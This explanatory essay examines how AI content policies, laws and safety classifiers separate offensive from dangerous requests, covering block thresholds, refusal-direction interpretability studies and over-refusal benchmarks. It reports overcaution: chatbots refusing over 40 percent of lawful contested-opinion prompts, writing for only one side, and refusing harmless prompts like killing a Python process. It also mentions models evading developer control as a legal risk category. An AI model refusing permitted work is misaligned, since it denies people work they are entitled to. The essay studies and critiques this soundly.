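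1. Root: nobody can override the rule in a conversation.
2. System: only OpenAI can.
3. Developer: a business that builds a product on the model can.
4. User: the person chatting can, by asking explicitly.
5. Guideline: context alone is enough, such as a request to talk like a pirate, which implies some swearing.

The rule against abusing individuals is at the user level, so a user can override it. If a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, refusing is a mistake under the Spec. The rules against hateful content about protected groups, praise for violent extremism, and detailed instructions for causing harm are all at the root level, so users can't override them. A slur is therefore forbidden as firmly as a recipe for a nerve agent, even if the user only wants to read it in private. The Spec separates insults from hate speech more firmly than it separates offensive content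 from dangerous content.

OpenAI says its model should write a roommate advertisement that says "No parents," but not one that says "No white people," because the second would be discriminatory. Federal housing law prohibits housing advertisements that exclude people based on race or because they have children, although at least one appeals court has held that the law doesn't apply to choosing a roommate. OpenAI's distinction seems to rest on which exclusion people find more offensive.

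Another pair of OpenAI's examples differs only in the user's stated intent. The model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter when asked, but refuse if the user adds that he wants to be sure of buying enough explosives. The answer provides almost no uplift in either case, since the formula is easy to look up. OpenAI's stated reason for refusing is that helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior," which concerns what the answer expresses. A better reason would be that the user has revealed a plan, so any help carries more expected harm.

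Other rules in the Spec do depend on uplift. The Spec lets the model translate, summarize or correct the grammar of most forbidden text that the user supplies, because someone who already has the text gains little from these changes. The model must not fill in missing steps or fix mistakes in a dangerous procedure, because doing so could help the user a great deal.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the rules in its Model Spec under five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. Foreseeable consequences are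 a better guide to danger than wording, but the firm boundaries still take priority.

The new version changes less than its new structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the levels of authority fundamentally the same. Users can still override user-level rules. However, OpenAI's account of the root level's purpose now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. Mowshowitz dislikes this change, and he has a point, because illegal output, such as song lyrics reprinted in breach of copyright, is often physically harmless.

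He also complains that several rules would give the same answer in many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An older example, in which a boy wants fresh taunts for a gay classmate, has the same weakness. The model should refuse whether the rule protects groups or individuals, so the example doesn't settle whether it should write jokes about gay men for a gay comedian.

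When the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec appeared in 2024, Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* proposed splitting its rule on dangerous information into one rule for catastrophic weapons and another for self-harm, because the weapons rule needs to be far more resistant to tricks. OpenAI has since given self-harm its own section, but in the 2025 version, one rule still covered both methamphetamine recipes and nuclear weapons.

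### Catastrophic risk and illegal speech in law

Companies separate offensiveness from danger much more sharply in their frameworks for catastrophic risk than in their usage policies. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and OpenAI's threshold for hacking depend on what a model can do, so producing slurs does not bring a model closer to either. OpenAI's framework also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when the company removed it and left it to the Model Spec and the usage policies.

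California wrote a similar limit into SB 53, a law signed in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

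- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is close to an uplift test, with a stricter comparison because a developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's model would have given the same answer.

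The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. The weapons risk includes models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, an encyclopedia entry. They must also describe the topics their models should refuse. These can include insults, which are not among the risks the code is meant to reduce.

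Illegal speech in the EU comes under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Member states and other EU laws define what content is illegal, and the Act regulates what online services do about it. A hosting service must let people report illegal posts and must explain its decision to a user whose post it removes. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risk that illegal content spreads through them. A racist post on X can therefore raise a problem under the Digital Services Act while falling far short of a systemic risk under the AI code.

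These laws leave a large gap between them. A chatbot that helps one man kill two people falls far below California's threshold. The Digital Services Act doesn't fit the case well either, because it mainly covers material that users upload and its spread to the public, whereas here the company's own software wrote an answer for one reader. That leaves the ordinary criminal and liability law at issue in the Florida State University suits, and the company's own policy. A usage policy probably matters most for violence on this scale.

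### The policies under human rights law

The Future of Free Speech has twice examined company policies against the United Nations treaty that protects freedom of expression. The treaty's test has the same three parts as Article 10's: clarity, a legitimate aim and necessity. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) applied this test to the policies of six chatbots, as collected on January 8, 2024. All six fell short, and none precisely defined which groups its hate-speech rule protected.

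They also compared the policies with the Rabat factors and concluded that the extent of dissemination is less worrying for chatbots than for social media, because a chatbot's answers don't automatically reach the public. Even so, the chatbots' hate speech rules seemed stricter than those of social media companies. That is hard to justify unless a company thinks writing a hateful sentence is itself worse than hosting someone else's.

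For the 2025 report, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined whom each hate-speech rule protects, why it exists, what content it covers, and who is exempt. Only the French company Mistral listed the protected traits precisely, and no company gave a clear reason for its rule. Google mentioned exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, but the researchers found them too vague to count. The group also tested the models' answers and found that they refused less than in 2024, so practice had improved faster than the written rules.

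The scoring was generous on necessity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all passed because they discussed refusals in technical reports or public statements, although their policies didn't explain why a ban on hate speech was the least restrictive measure that would work. A company can reduce refusals without deciding whether the underlying rule is justified.

xAI scored 11 out of 16 for its terms and policies, ahead of Anthropic's 7 and the 4 that OpenAI and Google each received. Its lead presumably owes something to having no hate-speech rule that could be vague. From the standpoint of free expression that makes sense. It is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know in advance what Grok will say about them in public.

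The researchers admit that human rights treaties don't bind companies and that nobody is certain how they apply to private conversations with a machine. They also examined only hate speech and disinformation. Rules on weapons have an obvious aim, but some would rate poorly for clarity. OpenAI's policy forbids using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons." Read literally, that stops a hunter from asking which rifle to buy for deer. OpenAI surely doesn't mean to ban such questions, and it could make that clear by limiting the rule to weapons intended for use against people.

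### Why companies go further than the law

Reputation is the reason OpenAI has stated most openly. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, published in 2024, included "Reflect well on OpenAI" among the three objectives for its models. The 2025 version refers to protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm." A company can reasonably want to avoid news stories about its chatbot using slurs, but embarrassment depends on how offensive an answer is and who sees it. A dangerous answer to a polite user may not embarrass the company until someone dies. A company that worried mainly about its reputation would therefore be too strict about offensive jokes and not strict enough about dangerous chemistry.

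Younger users are another reason, and the companies have recently tightened their rules for them. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on violence and weapons. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will give people under 18 less practical information about weapons. OpenAI is working to apply the stricter limits whenever it predicts that a user is under 18, even if the chats show no violent intent. A 16-year-old who hunts with her parents will lose some useful answers. Some loss is defensible because teenagers are more impulsive and can't legally buy most guns, but her parents and teachers would be better placed than OpenAI to judge what she needs.

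Part of OpenAI's announcement applies to users of all ages. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, including the attackers' equipment and how they obtained it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that this limit applies whatever the user's reason for asking, even if the information is available on other websites.

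That last rule makes more sense as an attempt to reduce the number of people who try an attack by not inspiring imitators. It can't be justified by uplift, because anyone can look up the facts. The rule may be worth having, but it also restricts historians of school shootings. OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown, so we can't tell how many of those people were dangerous.

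Business customers often want stricter rules than any government would impose. A bank, for example, doesn't want its assistant telling dirty jokes to customers asking about mortgages. The Model Spec lets developers add their own restrictions and relies on competition to discourage excessive ones. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept strict controls on such specialized bots, since people use them for a narrow task and can discuss politics elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't justify applying the bank's rules to everyone who uses ChatGPT.

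A global company also has to deal with many legal systems, and one strict rule is cheaper to run than dozens of local ones. But users in Texas could then end up with Turkish rules on jokes about presidents. The 2025 Model Spec offers a better solution by requiring the model to tell users what kind of information is missing and why when local law forces it to leave something out. Irene Khan, a United Nations expert on free expression, has argued that companies with policies based on human rights are better able to resist governments that want lawful speech removed.

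### Six requests

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot for each of the following:

1. a filthy limerick about the country's king;
2. an essay arguing that the country should stop admitting immigrants from one named country because they commit more crime;
3. a slogan for a wall: "No throne lasts forever";
4. a post to publish that evening: "The tax office, 10 tonight. Leave nothing standing";
5. courteous help with making a flu virus spread more easily between mammals;
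6. an explanation, for a school assignment, of why some vaccines contain a live virus.

The two legal columns show how the law would apply if a person had written or published the text. The policy columns combine each company's rules for users with what it has said about its models.

| Request | US law | European law | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick | Protected | Usually protected, though some states punish insults to heads of state | Allowed on request | Probably allowed |
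| Essay | Protected | Probably protected if civil, punishable if it stirs up hatred | Allowed if it doesn't demean the group | Unclear |
| Slogan | Protected | Depends on context | Allowed for a general audience | Allowed |
| Post | Punishable if violence is intended and likely | Punishable | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Flu virus | Helping is a crime if the helper knows or intends a violent use | Instruction is a crime if given for terrorism, with knowledge of the learner's plan | Detailed steps forbidden | Forbidden for weapons; safeguards may also block legitimate work |
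| Vaccines | Protected | Protected | Allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI's policy easily allows the limerick as long as it mocks the king himself. If it mocks his religion or a disability, it may count as hateful content, which no user can unlock. DeepSeek's ban on vulgar content would cover the limerick either way.

The essay is a harder case. In mid-2025 Anthropic prohibited promoting "discriminatory practices" based on nationality, among other traits. Many democracies have immigration rules that favor one country over another, and all such rules discriminate by nationality. A user who defended his own government's law could therefore break Anthropic's policy, although both legal systems would probably protect him. Claude might well write the essay, but the user couldn't tell that from the policy. OpenAI's ban on demeaning language is narrower, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed the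 freedom to debate without "arbitrary restrictions." Whether a claim about crime rates demeans people still depends on how the writer makes it and who is reading.

The 2025 Model Spec allows the slogan in political writing for the general public, but the model should refuse to write posts meant to stir anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25. American law would protect the slogan for either audience. OpenAI's concern here is manipulation, which can occur without offensive wording and may never lead to violence. The rule also covers much ordinary politics, since campaigns often write leaflets for young people.

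The policies and both legal systems mostly agree about the post. But a rule based on whether a post names a place and time would be a mistake, because protest notices also name them, as in "City hall, 6 p.m. Friday, bring signs."

The policies are much stricter about the flu virus than the law is, and for good reason. A scientist who politely answered a stranger's question would usually commit no crime, because she wouldn't know of a violent plan or want one, but her answer could be just as useful to an attacker. A company can refuse to answer without accusing anyone, and offer a verified laboratory another way to get help.

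No policy in the table forbids the vaccine question. But the student and the person asking about flu may use many of the same words, such as "virus," "strain" and "transmission." OpenAI's written rule separates the two requests by whether the answer would contain detailed, actionable steps, so a filter that looked only at the question's vocabulary would apply a different rule.

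## How classifiers and models sort harmful requests

Even a classifier that can tell the student's vaccine question from the request about a flu virus may mishandle one of them if none of its categories fits, or if the company sets the blocking threshold too high or too low.

### From text to a decision

A typical classifier works in four steps:

1. A neural network, often a small language model, processes the text.
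2. The network produces a raw score for each category, such as hate or weapons. The score can be any number, positive or negative.
3. A formula turns each score *s* into a probability between 0 and 1. A common one is p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), which turns a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of 3 into about 0.95.
4. The program compares each probability with a threshold and flags the text if any category exceeds its own.

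*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier with seven categories. It gives each category an independent probability, so one message can score high for both hate and violence. Each category's threshold starts at 0.5, and a company can change it without retraining the network. If no category passes its threshold, the output is the word "safe." Otherwise it is "unsafe," followed by the categories that passed and their scores.

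Many classifiers give less detail. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained on 13 kinds of risk, but its output is only three yes-or-no labels: whether a request is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether a response is a refusal. A company could use the probability of a "yes" as a score, but it would then be rating both insults and nerve agents on a single scale.

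The training labels can have the same problem. Six students labeled 1,275 difficult prompts for *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026), using a four-point scale from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful." One prompt labeled "Completely Harmful" asked for an insult for someone with a hairy back. The scale measures how certain the students were, not how serious the harm would be, and the researchers then reduced it to two labels, safe and harmful. A classifier trained on those labels can't learn from them that a bomb is worse than an insult. The students agreed only moderately, scoring 0.55 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

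### What the category lists separate

Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta lets anyone download, has 14 categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters. The industry consortium MLCommons uses the first 12 of these in its AILuminate safety benchmark.

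Both lists put hate and weapons in separate categories. Neither has a category for ordinary insults, so a cruel remark about someone's looks would usually not count as a hazard. But some categories mix different kinds of harm. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the definitions behind 17 such lists. Llama Guard's category for violent crimes covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. Enabling a crime is uplift and encouraging one is incitement, but endorsing one may only be offensive, as when someone praises an assassin who died centuries ago. The weapons category has no exception for facts found in any textbook, although the privacy category is limited to "nonpublic" information.

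OpenAI's moderation tool separates insults from threats more carefully. It has one category for harassment and another for harassment that includes violence or serious harm, and it divides hate in the same way. It is less precise about instructions. Its "illicit" category covers advice on any illicit act, and a second category covers advice that also refers to violence. A polite request about a flu virus may not mention violence, so it could end up in the same category as a request for shoplifting tips.

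Perspective, a Google tool for scoring online comments, has categories for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, but none for dangerous instructions. Google's filters for its Gemini models do have a category for dangerous content. Their hate speech category covers content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane", while their harassment category covers negative comments about protected traits, which is almost the reverse of how a lawyer would classify them.

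Other lists group violence with offensive language. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, puts violence, sexual content, hate and disturbing text under one heading, and instructions for crime and hacking under another, "malicious enablement." The "violence" category includes threats, incitement and gory description, so a horror story and a call to riot can both fall under it, though in separate subcategories. "Hate" includes insults aimed at individuals as well as attacks on protected groups. Nearly every subcategory also covers what a model may write, which is very useful. Under incitement, for example, a model may analyze historical violence without endorsing it.

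*Measuring What Matters*, a paper from a Singapore government team, attaches different penalties to its two levels of hateful text, such as a warning for a stereotype and an immediate ban for a call to violence. This comes closer than the other lists to fitting the penalty to the harm, but the levels depend on wording. Its example of the upper level is a flippant remark that old people are a burden and should be euthanized. Nobody is likely to act on that remark, and it would surely not count as incitement under the Rabat test.

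| List | Insult about looks | Racist stereotype | Call to attack a minority | Steps for making a nerve agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard and MLCommons | No category | Hate | Violent crimes or hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
| OpenAI moderation | Harassment | Hate | Hate with threats | Illicit |
| Perspective | Insult | Identity attack | Identity attack or threat | No category |
| UniSAFE | Hate | Hate | Violence or hate | Illicit and dangerous content |
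| Singapore team | Insults | Hateful, level 1 | Hateful, level 2 | All other misconduct, level 2 |

The Singapore list puts weapon instructions on the same level as its example of a user asking where to buy "kpods" (drug-laced vapes). That may be good enough for a government agency's chatbots, which few people would ask about nerve agents. The team advises drawing a finer distinction only when it leads to a different response. By that standard, a general-purpose chatbot should separate weapons from vapes, because they call for very different levels of caution.

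Developers sometimes merge categories because they lack training data. The seven-category classifier's list is based on the MLCommons list but combines weapons with violence, partly because too few public examples of weapons requests were available to train on. Developers have good reason not to publish such requests, so the most dangerous category is among the hardest to keep separate. The list also combines hate with defamation because both attack an identifiable target.

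### The blocking rule

Once a classifier has produced a probability, the company has to decide how high it must be before the request is blocked. Let p be the probability that a request breaks a rule. Let C_fp be the cost of blocking a harmless request (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of missing a harmful one (a false negative). Blocking does damage only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Answering does damage only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_fn. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

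> p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives p × (C_fp + C_fn) > C_fp, so the company should block when

> p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If missing a harmful request and wrongly refusing a harmless one are equally bad, the threshold for refusing is 0.5. If a miss is 10,000 times worse, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. If a company thinks that wrongly refusing a crude joke in a private chat is four times worse than writing one that breaks its rules, it should refuse only when the probability that the joke breaks them exceeds 0.8. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) applies the same formula to online comments with a threshold of 0.167, which treats a miss as five times as bad as a wrong block.

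For weapons, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between the cost of a miss and the cost of a wrong refusal is plausible. Suppose that one in 100,000 requests that break the weapons rule leads to an attack that would have failed without the model's help, and that such an attack does $1 billion of damage. The average miss then costs $10,000, compared with $1 for a wrong refusal that wastes $1 worth of the user's time. The $10,000 already takes uplift into account because it includes only attacks that needed the model's help to succeed.

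The threshold should also depend on what happens to a flagged request. If the company sends it to a weaker model that handles most harmless questions well, a mistake might cost only 10 cents, and the threshold falls to about 0.00001. A mistaken ban might cost the user $1,000, so if the ban would prevent the same $10,000 of expected harm, the threshold rises to 1,000/11,000, or about 0.09. A suspicion much too weak to justify a ban can therefore be enough to justify blocking an answer.

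### One threshold for everything

Suppose a service receives 20,000 rude requests in a day, each with a 5 percent chance of being real abuse, and 1,000 biology requests, each with a 0.1 percent chance of coming from someone who wants a weapon. A wrong block costs $1, missed abuse also costs $1, and a missed weapons request costs $10,000. These figures are invented, but they show what happens when the same threshold applies to both groups:

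| Threshold | Rude requests | Biology requests | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | Answered: $1,000 | Answered: $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.01 for both | Blocked: $19,000 | Answered: $10,000 | $29,000 |
| 0.0001 for both | Blocked: $19,000 | Blocked: $999 | $19,999 |
| 0.5 for abuse, 0.0001 for weapons | Answered: $1,000 | Blocked: $999 | $1,999 |

The high shared threshold lets the dangerous requests through, and the low one blocks 19,000 harmless rude requests. A threshold between them is the worst of the three because it blocks harmless rude requests and still lets the dangerous ones through. The rude requests are more likely to be abuse than the biology requests are to be about weapons, so a company that gradually lowers a shared threshold blocks the rude requests long before it blocks the dangerous ones.

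*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose designers sorted harm categories into tiers. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are in a "critical" tier, with zero tolerance and little room for harmless uses. Hate speech is in a "sensitive" tier, where context matters and the designers expect a "heavy false-positive risk." A company could decide separately for each tier how to weigh blocking harmless requests against missing harmful ones.

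### Why most weapons alarms are false

On average, 999 of the 1,000 biology requests that the separate thresholds block are harmless. The block is still worthwhile because, with the weights used here, answering one harmful request is as bad as refusing 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff with Fable 5 when it trained a classifier that also flags some harmless coding requests. The block benefits everyone, but its burden falls on a small group. A biologist may be refused every day, which is a good argument for letting verified researchers through.

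Rarity also makes a classifier's scores misleading. Researchers usually train and test classifiers on data with a much higher share of harmful text than a real service receives. In one test set used in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, half of the 435 comments were harmful. Suppose a classifier trained on such an even mix gives a biology request a score of 0.99, meaning odds of 99 to 1 that it is harmful. If only one in 100,000 real requests is about making a weapon, those odds shrink by a factor of about 100,000, to roughly 1 to 1,000, or a probability of about 0.1 percent. That is high enough to justify blocking the answer but far too low to justify a ban. A reviewer who took the score literally would think the user was almost certainly dangerous.

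The best classifier for insults may not be the best one for weapons, even if each gets the right threshold. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares models by their expected cost per request:

> R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the share of harmful content that gets through, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. A Qwen model had the lowest weighted error under most conditions, but a smaller OLMo model did better when harmful content was rare.

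With one weapons request in 100,000 and λ at 10,000, the miss rate has a weight of 0.1 in this formula and the false-alarm rate has a weight of nearly 1. Cutting false alarms by one percentage point would therefore lower the total about ten times as much as cutting misses by one point, even though each miss is much worse than a false alarm. For an epidemic, λ might be 10 million, which would raise the weight on misses to 100. Reducing misses would then matter far more than reducing false alarms, so treating all weapons as one category can also be a mistake.

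### Can a company trust the probability?

The blocking rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten requests scored at 10 percent is harmful. Accurate classifiers are often poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers it tested, but that their confidence was less reliable. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a classifier that reasons before it answers. Almost all of its scores (99.8 percent) were at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold hardly changed its decisions. When false alarms were limited to 1 percent, it caught only about a tenth as much harmful content as before.

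Calibration is especially hard to check at a threshold of 0.0001. A company would have to label about 100,000 requests with that score to find ten that were harmful. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem in software that either carries out a command automatically or asks for a review. When one type of mistake was weighted 100 times as heavily as the other, a threshold fitted to past data depended on a handful of errors. On new data, it gave one model an average loss of 0.90 per item, compared with 0.59 for the threshold from the formula. But a standard method of correcting the probabilities made the formula's results worse for another model, because it adjusted the whole range at once rather than the extreme end that mattered.

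*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to set a classifier's threshold without specifying how bad each kind of error is. One gives the best balance between catching harmful text and passing harmless text. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier misses none of them. This more cautious method suits weapons better than insults, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch new harmful requests. A single mislabeled example could also lower the threshold to almost zero.

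Researchers mostly rank classifiers by their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests they catch with the share of their alarms that are correct. In tests by Ferrao and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.69 across five benchmarks and WildGuard averaged 0.80. A missed insult and a missed weapons request count equally in these scores, so a company can't tell from them which classifier would better stop an attack.

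### Hate and crime inside a model

The model that answers the user can also refuse, and it has no explicit list or threshold. As it processes a request, it produces many numbers, called activations. Researchers can compare the activations for requests for hate speech with those for requests for help with crime to see whether the model represents the two in the same way.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal. For each kind, they took 32 requests that the model refused and 32 harmless ones that it answered. They recorded the model's activations at the last token before the reply, averaged them for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the refused average to get a direction that points from answering toward refusing. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions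 are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, the arrows for hate speech and crime assistance were about 23 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.917, which was the highest of any pair. The arrows for refusing hate speech and for declining a request that is too incomplete to answer had a similarity of 0.415. When the researchers added either the hate arrow or the crime arrow to the activations at high strength, the model refused all 200 test prompts, including the harmless ones.

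The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features. In the middle of the three layers they examined, 951 of the 1,000 features most closely linked to refusing hate speech were also among the 1,000 most closely linked to refusing crime assistance. Some features were specific to one kind of request, such as one labeled as targeted abuse and another as facilitating crime. GPT-4 wrote these labels, and it sometimes labeled the same feature quite differently when given different prompts.

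The similarity between the arrows for hate and crime doesn't prove that Gemma confuses the two. Both arrows start from the same pool of harmless requests and end at requests the model refused, and the researchers measured them just before the reply. The arrows may therefore mostly represent the decision to refuse, not the reason for it. Gemma could refuse hateful and criminal requests for different reasons and still produce similar arrows.

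The hate and crime arrows still differ, despite their similarity of 0.917. If each arrow has a length of 1, the part of the hate arrow at right angles to the crime arrow has a length of √(1 − 0.917²), or about 0.4. Later layers of the model could use that part to treat the two kinds of request differently.

### Judging harm and refusing

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked at the part of each category that the others don't share. They wrote pairs of requests that were alike except for the harm, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They kept 100 pairs for each of 11 categories, all of them pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Their method then had three steps:

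1. For each category, they averaged the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests, measured at the last token of the user's request. This gave a direction v for that category.
2. They did the same with a mixture of all the categories, which gave a direction for harm in general. Scaled to a length of 1, this is g.
3. They subtracted the general part from each category's direction, leaving v − (v · g)g. What remains is specific to the category and at right angles to general harm.

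They added each remainder to the activations for about 100 ordinary, harmless instructions. In one experiment they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and in another they checked whether the model refused to carry it out. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were very different for hate and illegal activity:

| Component added | Increase in judgments of harm | Harmless instructions refused |
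|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

The hate component made the model classify most of the harmless instructions as harmful, but it almost never led to a refusal. The illegal activity component had much less effect on the model's classifications and slightly more on its refusals. So in this model, at least, classifying a request as harmful and refusing it are partly separate, and the relationship between them varies by category.

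The refusal figures warrant caution because they come from about 100 instructions and amount to roughly one refusal for hate and seven for illegal activity. Park and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot," a method that agreed with human reviewers only 90 percent of the time when Joad and colleagues checked it on other responses. The researchers had removed the general harm component, which may well cause most of Qwen's refusals, so the 1.0 percent figure doesn't mean that the unmodified model answers nearly all hateful requests.

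The finding about judgments of harm is stronger. Hate and adult content, both largely offensive material, had the largest effects in all three models tested, and the ranking of the categories was very similar across models. Illegal activity had a much smaller effect, perhaps because the general component already contains most of what makes a crime seem harmful. But the experiment can't isolate offense from danger, because the "hate" category includes terrorism as well as racial abuse, and requests about weapons are divided between illegal activity and physical harm.

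The two studies may be compatible, because Park and colleagues measured activations at the end of the user's request, while Joad and colleagues measured them just before the reply. Park and colleagues also found that adding a category's own component in one layer usually increased the general harm signal in later layers. A model may therefore register hate and crime separately as it processes a request, then merge much of that information by the time it begins to answer. This is a guess, since neither study followed the same requests from one point to the other.

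Both studies used models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The newest came out in 2024, and all are far less capable than current models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Larger models may keep the categories further apart, but Joad and colleagues make no claim about them.

A model can also identify a user's aim correctly and still mislabel the request. Ferrao and colleagues trained classifiers to describe what a user wants before labeling the request. In at least six cases, one classifier described a harmless aim in much the same words as a better classifier did, then labeled the request harmful. It apparently gave more weight to alarming keywords than to its own description.

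Activations alone therefore can't show whether a model confuses offense with danger. A more direct test would keep the danger constant and change only the tone, for instance by asking how to pick a lock once politely and once with obscenities. If the model answers only the polite version, it is reacting to the offense, whatever the cosine similarity.

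## Where harmless requests are refused

A model that refuses an obscene question about picking a lock but answers the polite version is treating offensiveness as danger. If it refuses both versions because they mention locks, it is treating every answer about the topic as if it helped burglars. The user gets much the same refusal either way, but the two mistakes need different fixes. Making a model more tolerant of offensive material would help a satirist but not a biology student, who needs a more precise biology filter.

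### Contested opinions

For the 2024 report on chatbot policies, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also tested whether six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, would argue for what they call "soft" hate speech, meaning lawful speech that may cause pain to a community but doesn't amount to incitement to hatred under human rights law. Some prompts asked for the main arguments behind a controversial statement, and others asked for Facebook posts supporting or opposing it. The statements included claims that transgender women should not play in women's tournaments and that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. The chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts.

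The chatbots were also generally willing to write for one side of an argument but not the other, which is better evidence of a problem than the 40 percent figure. Posts for and against a tournament rule have the same subject and audience, and neither tells anyone how to hurt somebody. Danger could explain the difference only if one post were much more likely to lead to violence, which is hard to believe here. More likely, the chatbots avoided the side that would upset more people.

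Chatbots refused some requests for another reason. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in a summary of the report, quote the chatbot Pi declining to write anything that "takes a stand on controversial historical or political issues." A company may well want its chatbot to be neutral, but it would then have to refuse both posts or write both. The researchers describe their evidence as anecdotal and accept that rules other than those on hate speech may have caused some of the refusals.

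In 2025, The Future of Free Speech ran a larger test, using 64 lawful but controversial prompts about politics, human rights, misinformation and elections on each of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Refusals had fallen since 2024. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral were the most open. Alibaba's was uniquely restrictive on sensitive issues, probably more because of Chinese law than concern about offending people.

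Every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to set out arguments in the abstract than to write a social media post. Refusing to write the post protects almost nobody, because the user can turn a list of arguments into one himself in five minutes. There is still some sense in treating posts more cautiously, since they are meant for people who didn't ask for them.

The fall in refusals is hard to measure exactly because only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had models in both tests, and in 2025 the researchers used the companies' programming interfaces, which may not have the same instructions and filters as their apps. The problem also persists. The Oversight Board's 2026 test found far more refusals of political criticism when it was aimed at restrictive countries, and the Board warns that developers who build applications on these models could unintentionally pass the restrictions on. People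 using a writing app, for example, may never learn that its refusals come from another company's model.

### Alarming words and dialect

Single words triggered many early refusals of harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38 percent of them outright. GPT-4 refused far fewer, so even then a capable model could mostly distinguish harmless uses of such words from harmful ones.

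Researchers have since built much bigger tests of the same kind, such as OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench's tests of 32 models found that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests. Developers now compete to advertise low rates of false refusal. The leading models probably no longer refuse the Python question, but the classifiers around them may still flag it. Ferrao and colleagues' 2026 classifier correctly described a user's harmless aim but still labeled the request harmful, which seems to be the same mistake XSTest tests for.

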